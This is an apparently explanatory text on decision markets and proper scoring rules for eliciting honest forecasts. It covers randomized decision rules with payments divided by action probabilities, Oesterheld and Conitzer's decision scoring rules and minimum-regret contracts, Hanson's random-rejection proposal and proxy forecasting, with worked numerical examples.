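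The full-support requirement has a small exception when there is only one expert. Suppose the decision maker chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. An action reported at exactly zero then has no chance of being chosen, so the rule lacks full support, but Chen and Kash give a strictly proper payment rule for it. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proved that such exceptions occur only at isolated forecasts. Arbitrarily close to each one is another forecast that gives every action some chance of being chosen, so they doubt the exceptions have any practical use.

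*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises Othman and Sandholm's result by showing that if the forecasts determine the action, a proper payment can depend on the forecasts for the other actions only insofar as they affect which action is chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this limit by dropping the assumption that the decision maker pays each expert separately. Two or more experts compete in a zero-sum contest, and the decision maker favours actions they disagree about. Under those conditions he needs no lottery.

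A decision maker who chooses the decision rule that suits him best is also unlikely to end up with one that rewards honest forecasts. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the rule that maximises his own welfare destroys properness.

### Dividing the payment by the probability

If every action has some chance of being chosen, the decision maker can restore the incentive for honest forecasts with a method Chen and colleagues published in 2011. He applies any strictly proper scoring rule to the forecast for the action he took, then divides the payment by the probability with which he took it.

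Suppose he takes the better-rated action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The symmetric quadratic rule would pay the honest expert an average of 0.52 if he takes A and 0.82 if he takes B. He now pays 0.52/0.9 on average after taking A and 0.82/0.1 after taking B. The payment on B is large, but she collects it only one time in ten:

0.9 × (0.52 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.82 / 0.1) = 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34

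If she reports 0.05 for A, he takes B nine times out of ten, and B still contributes 0.82. One time in ten he takes A, and her false report is scored against the outcome. By her own beliefs, that report scores an average of 0.6 × (−0.805) + 0.4 × 0.995 = −0.085. Dividing the score by 0.1 exactly offsets the one-in-ten chance that he takes A, so her expected total is 0.82 − 0.085 = 0.735. Reporting honestly now earns her nearly twice as much.

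The division is as important as the lottery. If the decision maker used the same lottery but paid the ordinary score, an honest forecast would score an average of 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.55, and the lie would average about 0.73. She would still lie, because he would test her claim about A too rarely for the penalty to deter her.

Chen and Kash found that a market can also reward dishonest forecasts when it chooses the action by a lottery that follows the reported chances of success, even with a payment that is strictly proper for one expert. Suppose the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader arrives who agrees with both. An honest trader would leave them unchanged, but she maximizes her expected payment by changing both to 0.75. This lowers her own expected score by 0.005, but it lowers the expected score of the previous forecasts, which is subtracted from hers, by 0.010. The previous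 forecasts score higher when the chosen action succeeds, and her change makes success slightly less likely. The new forecasts no longer show which action is better, and another trader with the same beliefs would leave them there. Chen and Kash left open whether any randomized rule would work in a market. Dividing the payment by the final probability of selecting the chosen action solves the problem.

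The 2014 paper compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its score by that chance, so that each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

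Decision markets with ordinary refunds also give traders little reason to research unlikely actions. The employee considering a Boston share expected to make very little from it if the company was unlikely to choose Boston. If the exchange divided the gains and losses on each trade by the probability that the company would choose Boston, she would expect to make the full ten points between her estimate and the price, however small that probability was. Her expected gain from researching an unlikely action would then be as large as from researching the favourite, although she would usually collect nothing.

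### Why traders need not know the final probabilities

The probability φₐ depends on the final forecasts, which nobody knows until the market closes. This doesn't matter to a trader who cares only about her average payment, because dividing the payment by φₐ cancels the chance φₐ that the decision maker takes the action. She only needs to believe that every action will have some chance of being taken. In 2014, Chen and colleagues noted that the decision maker doesn't have to fix his decision rule in advance. He can look at the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, draw the action and then pay accordingly.

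Traders have to trust that the draw is genuine. If the decision maker announces a 10% chance for B but has privately ruled it out, forecasts about B will never be tested, and traders who suspect this face the same incentives as in the first example. He is also tempted to cheat, because an honest lottery sometimes requires him to take an action that everyone thinks is worse. And the result assumes that traders have no stake in which action he takes.

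Even with these assumptions, honesty is best only for a trader who considers nothing beyond her current forecast. The same is true of ordinary prediction markets. Someone who trades more than once may mislead the others, then profit by correcting them. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studied this behaviour in markets that use a scoring rule. According to the summary in *The Structure of Signals* (2012), bluffing is unprofitable if the outcome generates each trader's information separately, like several thermometers with unrelated errors. It can be profitable if the traders' pieces of information are independent of each other and combine to determine the outcome.

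*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a market with the logarithmic scoring rule in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If their information overlaps, so that each piece is worth less once the other is public, there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals hers in her first trade. If each piece is worth more once the other is public, there is an equilibrium in which she waits until after Bob's trade to reveal hers.

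Suppose Alice and Bob are trading on whether two coins landed the same way up, and each has seen a different coin. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so the first to reveal what they saw earns nothing, and the other can then move the price to 0 or 1 and take the whole profit. But if they are trading on how a single coin landed, and both have glimpsed it through a dirty window, the first to reveal what they saw can expect the larger share of the profit.

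Wang and Pfeiffer say that these results carry over to decision markets that divide payments by the probability, because traders expect the same payoff as in a set of separate prediction markets, one for each action. In 2014, Chen and colleagues were more careful, saying that such results carry over if a trader's information about one action has no bearing on the others. In that case, the market eventually combines everything the traders know, even if they plan ahead. If the information bears on several actions, they regard the question as open.

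The cautious version seems right, but it leaves open the usual case, in which a trader's information bears on more than one market. For example, an employee who has seen a forecast of national consumer spending knows something about both the shop in Arcadia and the shop in Boston. The equal payoffs still hold for her, but the theorems about timing cover only one market at a time. Chen and Kash cite work by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader misreports in one market to mislead someone in a related market, then profits there by correcting the mistake. Dividing the payoff by the probability of the chosen action doesn't prevent this.

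### Contracts that pay one over the probability

Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version of this scheme with tradable contracts. For each action and outcome, a contract pays 1/φₐ if the decision maker takes that action and the outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. There are no refunds. They prove that 1/φₐ is the payout that gives a trader the same expected profit from moving the prices as from making the same forecast under the scoring rule.

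Suppose the decision maker takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The expert gives A a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.1 chance. An "A succeeds" contract pays about $1.11 if he takes A and it succeeds, so its average value to her is 0.9 × 0.6 × $1.11 = $0.60. A "B succeeds" contract pays $10 if he takes B and it succeeds, so its average value to her is 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 = $0.10. In dollars, each contract is worth exactly the probability she gives that action of succeeding.

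Dropping the refunds also removes the distortion in the trick-coin example. Coin B, which has a 59% chance of always landing heads, traded far above $0.59 because its buyers expected a refund if it was all tails. Suppose instead that the organiser flips the coin with the higher closing price with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and pays 1/φ on heads. If B is all heads, its contract pays 1/φ with probability φ, an average of $1 for any φ, and if B is all tails, it pays nothing. The contract is therefore worth $0.59 from the first day, below the $0.60 of coin A, even if everyone expects the truth to come out before the close. This doesn't contradict Dynomight's theorem, which assumes that the organiser refunds buyers after a low close.

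The two designs have the same average payoffs but distribute the risk differently. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, a trader buys two contracts on an action's success from a logarithmic market maker, which raises the price from $0.50 to $0.88 and costs her $1.43. If the decision maker takes that action with probability 0.1, her results are:

| What happens | Tradable contracts | Scoring rule |
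|---|---|---|
| He takes the action and it succeeds | gains $18.57 | gains $5.66 |
| He takes the action and it fails | loses $1.43 | loses $14.34 |
| He takes another action | loses $1.43 | nothing |

If she believes the $0.88 price, her expected gain is about $0.33 in both columns. The difference between the columns is equivalent to a fair lottery ticket that costs $1.43 and pays ten times that with probability 0.1.

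A trader who buys contracts can never lose more than she paid, whereas under the scoring rule she might owe ten times that amount. But if she uses contracts to back an unlikely action, she will nearly always lose her money, so someone risk-averse may stay away even though the bet is favourable on average.

The contracts shift the risk to the organiser, who owes 1/φₐ on every winning contract. Traders may buy any number of contracts, so he can't know his largest possible loss in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that traders only sell contracts to him. He then knows his largest possible loss from the start, but traders have to be able to cover theirs. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest that an outside insurer could take on the risk from the random choice of action for a fee.

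There is little evidence on how people would behave in such a market. Wang and Pfeiffer cite laboratory experiments by Jian and Sami in which ordinary prediction markets performed about equally well with contracts and with direct forecasts, but they know of no similar comparison for decision markets. In Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents with different private information learn by trial and error to forecast the results of actions, and strictly proper decision scoring rules determine their rewards. These simulations test whether software can learn from such payments, but they can't show whether a person would research an action that the decision maker has a 2% chance of taking.

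## Paying an expert for a recommendation alone

A company that can open only one shop won't want to accept a one-in-ten chance of putting it in the worse town just to keep an expert honest about both. The decision maker can instead ask the expert to recommend one action and forecast only its outcome, and then always take that action. Chen and colleagues proposed this as the alternative to their lotteries. In its simplest form, the decision maker pays the expert a fixed percentage of the profit and asks for no forecast, so both want the most profitable action because they earn the most from it.

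The problem is easier still for a farmer deciding whether to insure his crop against hail, because he will see whether hail falls either way. He can pay an adviser according to what her recommendation would have earned him, whether or not he followed it, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* gives a rule of this kind. Deciding whether to open a shop is harder, because nobody sees the revenue of a shop that the company didn't open.

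### Which decision makers it works for

Each action leads to some probability distribution p over outcomes, and Chen and colleagues assume that the decision maker can rank these distributions. They ask when a payment based on the expert's forecast and the outcome will make her recommend the action he would rank highest if he knew what she knows. With two or more actions, this is possible if and only if there is a convex function G, with a slope defined everywhere, that gives the higher number to whichever of two distributions he strictly prefers. The payment after outcome ω is then the earlier formula for honest payment, without the division by the action's probability:

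S(p, ω) = G(p) − G′(p) · p + G′(p)[ω]

An honest expert expects a payment of G(p), so she recommends the action with the largest G(p). She doesn't need to know the decision maker's preferences, because the payment formula already includes them.

Under any payment formula, the expert ranks actions by a convex function of their outcome probabilities. For a fixed report, her expected payment is linear in those probabilities. She picks the report with the highest expected payment for each action, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. If no convex function fits the decision maker's ranking, she will sometimes give him the wrong advice.

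Anyone who maximises an expected value meets the convexity condition, because an expected value is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. This includes a cautious investor who maximises the expected value of some curved function of money. A parent with one sweet and two children may not meet the condition. If she prefers tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright, she ranks a mixture above both of the options it combines, which no convex function can do.

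If G is strictly convex, the expert must also forecast the whole distribution honestly to earn the most. But a decision maker who maximises expected value can't use a strictly convex G when there are more than two possible values.

### Why the payment has to rise with the value

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out every payment formula that suits such a decision maker. As before, a formula is proper if no report earns the expert more on average than an honest one. Here, an honest report names the action she believes is best and gives her true forecast of its result.

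Suppose the expert expects the Boston shop to earn 1.2 and the Arcadia shop 0.8, in hundreds of thousands of dollars. Let F(μ) be the payment an honest expert expects when the action she recommends has expected value μ. If F(0.8) were larger than F(1.2), she would recommend Arcadia and forecast its earnings accurately. To prevent this, F must never fall as μ rises, and it must rise if she is to expect a larger payment for recommending Boston.

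Her expected payment can depend on the forecast only through the expected earnings of the town she recommends. Suppose she were paid more on average for recommending a town certain to earn 1.2 than for one that earns 0.6 or 1.8 with equal chances. She would still prefer the certain town if it earned slightly less than 1.2, and the company would get the worse shop.

It follows that once she has forecast an expected value of r, her payment must be a straight line in the actual result y. A bonus for revenue above 1.5, for instance, would make her favour a gamble over a safe town with a better average. Each forecast r gives her one such line, and she chooses the line that is highest at her true μ. F is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, and the line for r touches it at r:

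s(r, y) = F(r) + f(r) × (y − r)

Here f, the slope of F, is never negative. Conversely, any convex F that never falls gives a proper rule, because a convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines.

The theorem itself is more general, because it lets the decision maker have private information. Let Q be the expert's forecast of what he knows, and let μ list the expected values of her recommendations, one for each thing he might know, each multiplied by its probability. A rule is proper if and only if an expert who believes (Q, μ) and reports (Q̂, μ̂) expects

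f(Q̂, μ̂) · ((Q, μ) − (Q̂, μ̂)) + F(Q̂, μ̂)

where F is convex, f is a slope of F, and the entries of f that multiply expected values are never negative. The result sets aside a few extreme forecasts, such as one that equals the best possible outcome.

### Selling shares at a rising price

The simplest rule that elicits both the recommendation and its value is s(r, y) = r × y − r²/2, which suits values that are always positive. It is half of the payment that Chen and Kash gave for outcomes of different value. The expert in the shop example can expect the following:

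| Recommendation | Forecast | Average payment, by her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.2 (honest) | 1.44 − 0.72 = 0.72 |
| Boston | 1.5 | 1.80 − 1.125 = 0.675 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Arcadia | 0.8 (accurate) | 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 |
| Arcadia | 1.2 | 0.96 − 0.72 = 0.24 |

Misstating Boston's value by d costs her d²/2, and recommending Arcadia costs her more than half her payment even if she forecasts it perfectly.

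Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret every proper rule as a sale of shares in the project. Each share pays the expert one unit for each unit of value that the decision maker obtains. Under the rule above, the price of the next share equals the number she already holds, and she buys until the price equals what she thinks a share is worth. If she thinks a share is worth 1.2, she buys 1.2 shares for 0.72 in total, and the decision maker can read her forecast from the size of her purchase. Owning shares makes her want the best action, and the rising price makes her reveal the value she expects from it. Prices mustn't depend on which action she recommends, or she would have a reason to recommend the one with the cheapest shares.

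Other price lists also work. The decision maker could give her one share free and offer a second for 1.0. She would still recommend Boston, but he would learn only whether she expects more or less than 1.0. If he gives her a fixed number of shares and sells none, he is paying her a plain percentage of profit.

The expert loses money on her shares whenever the shop earns less than half her forecast. If she forecasts 1.2 and the shop earns 0.4, she owes 0.24. Adding a flat fee to her pay covers such losses without changing her incentives, provided the decision maker caps the forecasts and can afford the fee.

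### Advising a board that has a secret

The theorem allows for private information, so it covers the earlier case in which the board knew whether the chief executive's secret product worked. The shares were worth $100 without him. With him, they were worth $130 if the product worked and $60 if it didn't. A single expert can recommend a plan, which here is to keep him if the product works and dismiss him otherwise.

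She receives two kinds of shares, one that pays only if the product works and one that pays only if it fails. In hundreds of dollars, the plan is worth 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 in the first case and 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 in the second. With the same rising prices for each kind, she expects to earn 0.65²/2 + 0.50²/2, or about 0.34, compared with 0.25 if she advised dismissal in both cases. The board can also pay her by an ordinary scoring rule for her forecast that the product will work, because her advice doesn't affect whether it does.

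There is no selection bias, because she states a separate value for each thing the board might know, rather than one value averaged over whatever leads it to act. But she has to trust the board to report truthfully what it knew, since its report determines which of her shares pay.

### What the forecast can no longer tell

Without a lottery, an expert who recommends an action can be given a strict incentive to be honest about only one feature of its results, the expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule gives her a strict incentive to report truthfully the variance or the probability of any particular outcome. A company therefore can't use this method to find out how likely the Boston shop is to lose money, and it learns nothing dependable about Arcadia either.

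Extra payment for accuracy would make her favour predictable actions, as the symmetric quadratic rule did earlier. But the proof concerns exact incentives, and a small departure from them does limited harm. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 0.03 times the quadratic score for forecasting whether revenue will exceed 1.5. An honest forecast scores between 0.5 and 1 on average, so recommending a more predictable town raises her expected bonus by at most 0.015. Boston pays her 0.72 under the main rule, so only a town worth at least 1.187 could tempt her, and the company would lose at most about $1,300 of expected revenue. Many managers would accept that loss to get a forecast of the risks.

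Once the company has committed to Boston, it can also pay a second forecaster by an ordinary scoring rule to predict the details, because her forecast can't change the choice of city.

### Several experts in turn

Chen and colleagues left open how several recommending experts should pool their beliefs and divide the credit. If they recommend in turn under a market scoring rule, subtracting the previous score causes the same trouble as it did when experts forecast every action. Suppose the first expert has recommended Boston at 1.2. The second discovers that Boston will earn only 1.0, while Arcadia is still worth 0.8. She expects to gain 0.02 by correcting Boston's forecast and 0.08 by recommending Arcadia at 0.8, so she sends the company to the worse town.

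The expert's expected gain is half the squared difference between the old forecast and the true value of the action she recommends, so she can earn as much by recommending a disappointing action as an excellent one. Subtracting the old score leaves her with 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 of a share, so she earns more when the shop earns less.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no design avoids this. In their model, the experts start from a common view and each then learns something private. If a scheme leads them to the best action in equilibrium whatever they have learned, then each expert's payment, given the others' reports, must be a proper decision scoring rule. So nobody may hold a negative number of shares, which rules out short selling, the usual way for a trader to profit from bad news.

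Some schemes meet the condition. Each expert can report what she has learned and submit a plan for what to recommend given the others' reports. The decision maker applies the plans to the reports, follows the majority recommendation, and pays everyone by a separate proper rule. If the others are honest, each expert does best by being honest too.

But he can't reward experts for changing his mind. Suppose he initially expects 1.2 from Boston and 0.8 from Arcadia. One consultant confirms both numbers. Another finds that Boston would earn 0.3 and Arcadia 1.2, so he changes his choice. Both recommend a town worth 1.2, so both must expect the same payment. An expert who knows nothing useful also gets paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each expert's stake beforehand, according to how much her kind of information is usually worth to him. This seems workable for a consultant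 with a track record, but it doesn't reveal, as a market can, who is well informed.

The theorem assumes that the other experts' reports never rule out any possibility. If one expert sometimes knows the best action for certain, the decision maker can follow her on those occasions and pay a second expert purely for accuracy, since the second expert's report can't affect the choice.

### Experts who must do research first

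So far we have assumed that the expert already has her beliefs, so the size of the payment doesn't matter. A trillionth of the profit would keep her honest, but it wouldn't persuade her to study rents in Boston.

The rising price list can also reward useless research more than useful research. The expert who forecasts 1.2 for Boston expects a payment of 0.72. Suppose one study would reveal whether Boston will earn 0.9 or 1.5, with equal chances. Boston beats Arcadia's 0.8 either way, so the study is useless to the company, but it raises her average payment to 0.765 because she can buy fewer shares after bad news and more after good news. Another study, which would reveal whether Arcadia will earn 0.35 or 1.25, is worth $2,500 to the company on average but raises her payment only to about 0.751. If the two studies cost the same, she will do the useless one. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer,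 a fixed share of the result is the only kind of payment that keeps her recommendation honest and never creates this preference.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, ask how large the share should be when the decision maker doesn't know what the experts could find out or what it would cost them, and never sees how hard they worked. His profit is his gain over what he would expect with no research. His regret is the difference between the profit he could have had if he had known all this and directed the research himself, and the profit he keeps after paying the experts. He wants the contract that minimizes his worst possible regret.

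Suppose a decision maker consults one expert, whose best research would add $100,000 to his expected profit, and offers her a share α of the gain. If the research costs her nothing, he has given away α × $100,000 needlessly. If it costs slightly more than α × $100,000, she doesn't do it, and he misses a net gain of nearly (1 − α) × $100,000. At a share of 30%, the worst case is a loss of $70,000. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, so he should offer her half the gain, which keeps his regret to at most $50,000.

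With n experts, the decision maker pays each of them 1/(n + 1) of the gain and keeps the same fraction himself. His regret is then at most n/(n + 1) of the value of the research, and no other contract guarantees a limit as low, including those that also ask for forecasts. The guarantee is still weak, because three experts together receive three quarters of the gain, and his regret may be as much as three quarters of the value of the research. It also holds only in the equilibrium that is best for him. If each expert's findings are useless without the others', they may all do nothing, because nobody gains by working alone.

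The decision maker can limit his regret further if he knows more about the experts. Suppose each expert can obtain one piece of information, and all have access to the same information at the same cost. Suppose also that any set of findings either is worthless if one piece is missing or contains a redundant piece. The best contract then gives identical experts unequal shares. With two experts, one gets 40% of the gain and the other 20%, which lowers the limit on his regret from two thirds to 60%. Three cases are equally bad for him: the research is free, one piece is enough but costs just over 40% of the gain, or he needs two pieces that each cost just over 20%. Equal shares of a third would protect him more than necessary in the last case and too little in the second.

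A principal who knows that research costs little can offer the expert much less than half of its value. With one expert, a share of α guarantees the principal at least (1 − α)(v − c/α), where v is the value of the research and c is its cost. If c is 1% of v, a 10% share leaves the principal at least 81% of v. The half share therefore suits a principal who knows nothing about costs, but a company hiring consultants usually knows something about them.

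All these contracts require the expert to bear her share of any loss. She may discover that every option is bad and want to withdraw, and the law may stop the company from collecting her share. These problems disappear if the company can always abandon the project at no cost, because the expert can then recommend abandoning it.

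## What randomized choice costs, and substitutes for it

Choosing an action by lottery removes decision selection bias, because traders learn nothing about the economy or a chair's motives from the draw. It can also give traders a reason to be honest about every action. How well it works depends on which of two designs is used. The first occasionally makes the decision at random and lets every bet on the chosen action stand, while the second lets bets stand only when the decision was random.

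### Why a little randomness changes little

In the bronze bull model, for example, the statue lowers welfare by 0.1, and the market approves it with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times.

Suppose the organiser uses the first design and tosses a coin in 5% of cases. The chance of approval in good times is now 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785, and in bad times it is 0.215. Approval is still a strong sign of good times, so the prices hardly move:

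| | "Approve" price | "Reject" price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5% of decisions random, all bets on the chosen action stand | 0.7925 | 0.6075 | 0.185 |
| Bets stand only if the decision was random | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

If a share ε of decisions is random, the difference under the first design is 0.3 × (1 − ε) − 0.1. This is negative only when ε is above two thirds, which means the market makes less than a third of the decisions.

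Under the second design, traders consider only the cases in which the coin decided. In those cases, good times are as likely after heads as after tails, so the prices show the true effect however rare the coin toss is. Hanson described this design in a 2006 article that he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*. The decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The relevant prices are those conditional on the double one. Dynomight uses a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, and may follow the prices. If it shows 20, the bets stand and a coin decides.

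Chen and colleagues proposed dividing each payment by the probability of the chosen action, which also repairs the first design. If a coin toss decides 5% of the time, the action that the prices reject still has a 2.5% chance. When the organiser builds the bull against the prices, "approve" contracts pay forty times as much, which makes up for the times when he doesn't build it. The contracts are then worth 0.65 and 0.75 again.

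### The price of a worse action

Suppose traders correctly expect $120,000 from a Boston shop and $80,000 from one in Arcadia. Giving Arcadia a 5% chance in a lottery costs the company $2,000 on average. The lottery is worth that much if it raises the chance that the better town has the higher price by at least five percentage points.

Dividing payments by that 5% chance also multiplies gains and losses on Arcadia trades by 20, which raises the sponsor's risk. An automated market maker that could lose at most $69 in an ordinary market could lose nearly $1,400 in this one. Cutting Arcadia's chance to 1% would lower the average cost of the lottery to $400 but raise the multiplier to 100, so the company can't keep both the cost and the multiplier low.

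Choosing at random does little harm when mistakes are minor. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested letting people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's appeal. If he read only the appeals with a price above 25%, refunds on unread appeals would push up the prices of weak ones, as refunds did for the trick coin.

Dynomight suggests that Alexander always read appeals priced above 25%, and read the others only when a ten-sided die shows a ten. The stakes on those others would be ten times higher, so a bet of $1 against $4 becomes $10 against $40. The only extra work for Alexander is reading a tenth of the unpromising appeals. He can still read every promising one, since nobody needs a forecast of what happens to an unread appeal.

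### Money that waits for a rare event

Refunds also weaken traders' incentive to correct prices. With a 20-sided die and a coin, bets on approval stand 2.5% of the time. A trader who finds a contract 10% too cheap therefore expects to earn only 0.25% on her money. If the market lasts a month, a savings account paying 4% a year would earn her about 0.33%, so she has no financial reason to correct the error.

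A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* also objected that if bets stand only 0.1% of the time, the sponsor needs a thousand times as much money in the market to make research worthwhile. The post's author replied that paying a thousand times as much, one time in a thousand, should cost only slightly more than paying the ordinary amount every time, because companies would sell insurance against it. Another suggestion, which needs no insurer, is for the organisation to run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that all but one, drawn at random, will end in refunds. Its total bill is then predictable, and traders can use the same money in all 1,000 markets. But few organisations have 1,000 questions that they would be willing to decide at random.

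Splitting a dollar also frees most of a trader's money. The bank that splits $1 into "Democrats win" and "Democrats don't win" can also split it by the result of the lottery. A claim that pays $1 only if the lottery approves the policy should cost about $0.025, so a trader can make a $1,000 bet in the "approve" market by buying $25 of these claims and staking them there. If the contract is 10% too cheap, she expects to earn $2.50, or 10% of what she paid.

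Somebody has to hold the other claim, which pays $1 in the remaining 97.5% of cases. A firm that held such claims in many unrelated markets would bear little risk, so the problem of idle money seems solvable. The size of the bets is a harder problem. The trader has to bet forty times as much to earn what her research would earn in a market that always settles, and someone has to take the other side. Rare settlement also makes it cheap for anyone with an interest in the decision to push the price.

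### Actions nobody should try at random

Dynomight hopes NATO won't use a die to decide on a no-fly zone. The lottery wouldn't work anyway, because traders know no government would risk a war over a die roll. They would expect a refund, or some excuse, even if the roll called for the no-fly zone. The more harmful an action is, the less believable the lottery becomes. A decision maker who leaves a harmful action out of the lottery is back to a forecast that nobody tests fairly.

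Lotteries suit research funding much better, because projects that a funder wouldn't have picked may still be worth running. Dynomight imagines gathering proposals for a hundred expensive randomized trials, such as one on salt and mortality, and opening a market on the result of each. The funder draws five at random, runs them and pays the traders who forecast their results. Traders in the other 95 markets get their money back, and the funder uses the prices in those markets to pick ten more trials. Because exactly five markets settle, a trader who stakes $1 in each of the hundred can lose at most $5.

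Chance can sometimes replace a deliberate lottery. Hanson has suggested bets on a presidential election that stand only if the vote is very close, since the winner is then nearly random. Dynomight worries that a close result can have effects of its own. Suppose one candidate would refuse to accept a narrow defeat, leading to riots that encourage a foreign rival to start a war. The bets would then make the other candidate look dangerous, even if she would be the safer president after a clear win. The method measures the effect of electing someone narrowly, which is usually but not always close to what voters want to know.

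Another substitute is to run separate markets for each state of the world, as in the example of the nuclear threat. A board thinking of dismissing its chief executive could open four markets, two for dismissing and two for keeping the executive, each with and without a recession. Dynomight advises against it. The conditions have to include everything that affects both the decision and the share price, and leave out anything the decision affects. A national recession could probably be included, but a cut in the company's credit rating might result from the dismissal.

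### Rejecting one approved proposal in twenty

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, but never randomly accept changes it would have rejected. The futarchy loses the expected benefit of the changes it randomly rejects, but Hanson thinks this loss is much smaller than the loss from adopting changes that the market had rejected. Random acceptance would also encourage resubmission. If every rejected proposal had a 2.5% chance of random adoption, a group could keep resubmitting a hopeless proposal until it was adopted.

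Rejection isn't always the cautious choice, though. A government that randomly rejects a bank rescue during a run is taking a drastic step.

Hanson expects this scheme to give good estimates conditional on not adopting a proposal, but accepts that estimates conditional on adopting it may still be biased. One reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and for the bronze bull they would. The market rejects the bull in half of all cases and the lottery rejects it in another 2.5%, so fewer than one rejection in twenty is random. The "reject" price rises only from 0.60 to about 0.61, when it should be 0.75. The "approve" price stays at 0.80, and the market still approves the bull.

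The scheme does better with proposals that traders are almost sure will pass. If the market would approve a proposal 99% of the time, the market rejects it in 1% of cases and the lottery in about 5%. Five out of six rejections are then random, so the "reject" price is close to the truth.

In the reader's version, "reject" bets stand only after a random rejection, and the bull's "reject" price is 0.90. This is further from 0.75 than the biased price was, but it leads to the right decision. The lottery rejects only proposals that the market has approved, and 80% of those approvals come in good times. The "approve" price of 0.80 reflects the same mix of good and bad times, so subtracting the "reject" price from it cancels the two errors and gives −0.10, the true effect of the statue.

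In this version, traders may have no incentive to stop the market from rejecting a good proposal. Bets on a rejected proposal are refunded, so a trader who can't push the price past the approval threshold by herself gains nothing by correcting it.

Hanson added a note to the essay on 30 January 2026 saying that Scott Alexander thinks he has a solution, but Hanson didn't describe it.

### Forecasting a test instead of the outcome

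Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random decisions by paying experts to forecast a proxy for the outcome. The decision maker can check the proxy whichever action she takes, so she never has to take a worse action to give the experts a reason to forecast honestly.

Suppose a company can put one of two product lines into production. The manager has tested one of them on customers and kept the result secret. Each expert has a hint of her own about one of the lines. The experts take turns forecasting the chance that a test of each line would go well. The manager then reveals the test result and pays the experts by a market scoring rule. An expert can't gain by steering the manager towards either line, because her pay doesn't depend on which one the manager chooses. Since no bet is void, the choice doesn't distort the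 forecasts.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's set-up, a line that would succeed produces a good hint or test result two thirds of the time, and one that would fail does so one third of the time. An expert with a good hint about line 1 gives it a 67% chance of success. She should put the chance of a good test at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 56%. (In their worked example she reports 67%, which is the chance that the product succeeds.) A second expert has a good hint about line 2 and raises the forecast of a good test on that line to 56%. The manager's test of line 1 went badly. Line 1 now has one good sign and one bad one, while line 2 has one good sign, so the manager chooses line 2.

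The first expert loses a little money in this case despite being honest, and the second earns nothing because the manager didn't test line 2. Both expect a small profit in advance, but the noisy proxy makes it much smaller. Under the quadratic rule, the first expert expects to gain (5/9 − 1/2)², about 0.003, from a test of line 1. If the manager could pay her according to whether the line succeeded, she would expect (2/3 − 1/2)², about 0.028. To give her the same incentive through the proxy, the manager would have to pay nine times as much, or eighteen times as much if the test was equally likely to be on either line. That is close to the multiplier of 20 for an action with a 5% chance of being chosen, but the company never has to launch the worse product.

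Some randomness is still needed, because the experts mustn't know which line the manager tested. If they knew it was line 1, they would have no reason to be honest about line 2.

A manager with no information of her own can get a proxy from the experts. She can give one expert a share of the profit in return for a hint, then pay the others to forecast that hint. Or she can set two experts apart and pay them when their reports agree. This method, called peer prediction, was developed for reports that nobody can check, such as restaurant reviews. Two lazy experts could always agree by giving the same answer every time, so the manager uses their reports on earlier, similar questions to penalise such agreement. Unlike the profit share, peer prediction doesn't require her to wait for the product's results.

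Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version with the manager's own signal in a simulation with three software agents. After about five million rounds of trial and error, the agents' forecasts had settled, and the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model given every signal. Wang and Pfeiffer generated the signals to meet the method's assumptions and left tests with people to later work.

In practice, a proxy works only if it is related to the outcome and the manager knows how. If customers in tests love gadgets that they never buy, the experts will forecast the tests well and the company will launch a gadget. Even a good proxy draws out only information that helps predict it. An expert who knows that a supplier is about to double its prices can't earn anything by revealing this if the price rise won't affect the customer test.

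The experts' hints also have to be independent of the proxy, apart from what both reveal about the product. If an expert's hint comes from the same survey as the manager's test, the expert's forecast will look like a second good sign, and the manager will put the chance of success at 80% when the evidence supports only 67%. If the test result leaks, or the expert who supplied the proxy colludes with the others, the experts can forecast the result perfectly and ignore everything else they know. The manager could also misreport the result to save money, though she could reassure the experts by leaving it with a notary beforehand.

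Finding a proxy is easiest when the company can try every option on a small scale. For a new shop, a market stall in each town for a week would probably be enough. For a no-fly zone, the only available proxy may be another expert's opinion, so the organiser would be paying experts to predict what other experts think.

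## Traders who have a stake in the decision

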